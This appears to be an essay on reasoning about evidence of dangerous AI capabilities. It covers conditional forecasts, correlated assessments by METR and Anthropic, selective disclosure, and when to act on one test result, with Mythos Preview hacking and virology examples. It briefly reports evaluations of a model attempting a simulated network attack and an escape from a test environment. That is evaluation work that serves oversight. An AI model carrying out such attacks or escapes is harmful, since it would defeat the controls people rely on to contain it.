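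Conditional forecasts go further because the panel decides in advance what each result would mean. In this example, a strong result has a 60% chance if the developer will cross the threshold and a 20% chance if it will not. The panel should then say 20% for a strong result and 4% for a weak one. Its answers are easy to check for consistency. It expects a strong result about 23% of the time, and

23% × 20% + 77% × 4% = 7.7%

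If the weighted average differs much from the panel's overall forecast, the panelists have misjudged something. Conditional forecasts can still go out of date, as the virology panel's did when a laboratory trial changed what a high test score seemed to mean.

### Sources that agree because they share evidence

Agreement between two assessors is persuasive if either could have found that the other was wrong. In the same example, two independent tests with strong results would each triple the odds, raising the probability from 8% to 43%. Suppose instead that the second assessor repeats the first one's finding 80% of the time and does original work the other 20%. After a positive first finding, the second has a 92% chance of being positive if the developer will cross the threshold and an 84% chance if it will not. The second finding therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and the final probability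 is about 21%.

METR's check of Mythos 5.1 is somewhere between these extremes. METR agreed with Anthropic that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, together with background information about trends and earlier models. METR also ran a few tests itself, in which the model did impressively well at speeding up the training of a small language model but was below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual arguments. The results of those tests deserve more weight than METR's agreement with Anthropic.

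METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report used a similar mixture of evidence. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists sources including Anthropic's own report and system card, METR's time horizons, and impressions of the model in public use. The time horizons are independent of Anthropic's staff surveys but not of a field-wide trend that METR built from the same measurements.

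Even an outside index can depend on the developer's own tests. Epoch AI found that much of Mythos Preview's lead in hacking came from four groups of tests. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one of them, but another was Anthropic's own test of stealing from simulated digital contracts. Assessors can reduce this dependence by repeating the analysis without the developer's tests.

Selective disclosure also weakens evidence. Suppose a test gives a reassuring result for 80% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones. A single reassuring result halves the odds that a model is dangerous. But if a developer runs five such tests independently and publishes only one reassuring result, almost every safe model and 92% of dangerous models will have one to publish. The published result then lowers the odds of danger by only 8%. Publishing a list of planned tests in advance would restore most of the result's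 value.

Developers may withhold results for good reasons, but readers still lose information. Anthropic redacted many of its early indicators of faster research from its public risk report because they are sensitive. In METR's pilot, companies could withdraw without readers learning of it. Selective publication can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Striking examples of what one model can do don't show that other models can't do the same. For example, Anthropic publicised several software flaws that Mythos Preview had found, but, as Epoch AI notes, the startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise them.

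### When the two kinds of evidence conflict

Sometimes a field-wide trend implies that a dangerous ability is a year away, but one company's new model already appears to have it. One response is to keep relying on the trend until several models depart from it. Single results are noisy, long-running trends have continued after many apparent breaks, and a developer that runs many tests will get false alarms. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

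The other answer is to act on a single strong result because waiting is risky. If AI progress has sped up, several more models may arrive before anyone is sure, and each could be more dangerous than the last.

In April 2026, Anthropic responded differently to two risks from the same model, Mythos Preview. It reported in the system card that its capability index had started rising faster, but concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for automated research and kept monitoring the trend. Because of the model's hacking capabilities, it restricted access immediately.

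The case for patience on research has held up fairly well. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility that a faster trend had begun, but also considered extra computing power and tuning to Anthropic's internal benchmarks as explanations for the jump. By September, Anthropic's released models seemed to be improving at roughly the old pace, though this took five months to learn, and Model 2 and the November dispute leave it in doubt. Ignoring the jump altogether would still have been a mistake, because the later models stayed above the old trend line.

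The evidence about hacking was more direct. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. But it failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment. Two months later, Epoch AI confirmed a large jump in the ability to exploit flaws, with an interval that excluded a lead of zero, although the gain in finding flaws was less clear. Someone who had waited for several models to depart from the trend would have had no reason to restrict Mythos Preview.

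The biological evidence shows why it is unwise to react too strongly to one test. Anyone who treated the 1.5% implied by o3's virology score as settled would have been far above the 0.2% that a different panel gave after the laboratory trial. Strengthening safeguards in 2025 would still have been sensible, because newer models might help novices more.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate what to believe from what to do. A precaution is worth taking when

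probability of danger × loss it would prevent > cost of the precaution

If releasing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, delay is worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. A trend that implies a 2% probability would not justify delay, but one test result with a likelihood ratio of three would raise the probability to 5.8%, which would. The developer can therefore delay while still believing that the trend is probably right.

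This argument is strongest for precautions that a company can reverse. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5, with extra safeguards, in June. An indefinite halt to development would need much stronger evidence, because the harm it does grows with every false alarm.

The argument also applies less to good news. If one test suggests that a model is safer than the trend implies, waiting for a second usually means some delay and expense, while removing safeguards too early could do far more harm. After the laboratory trial, the median forecaster reasonably lowered their estimate of epidemic risk by a third, but the lower estimate would have been a poor reason to remove the filters.
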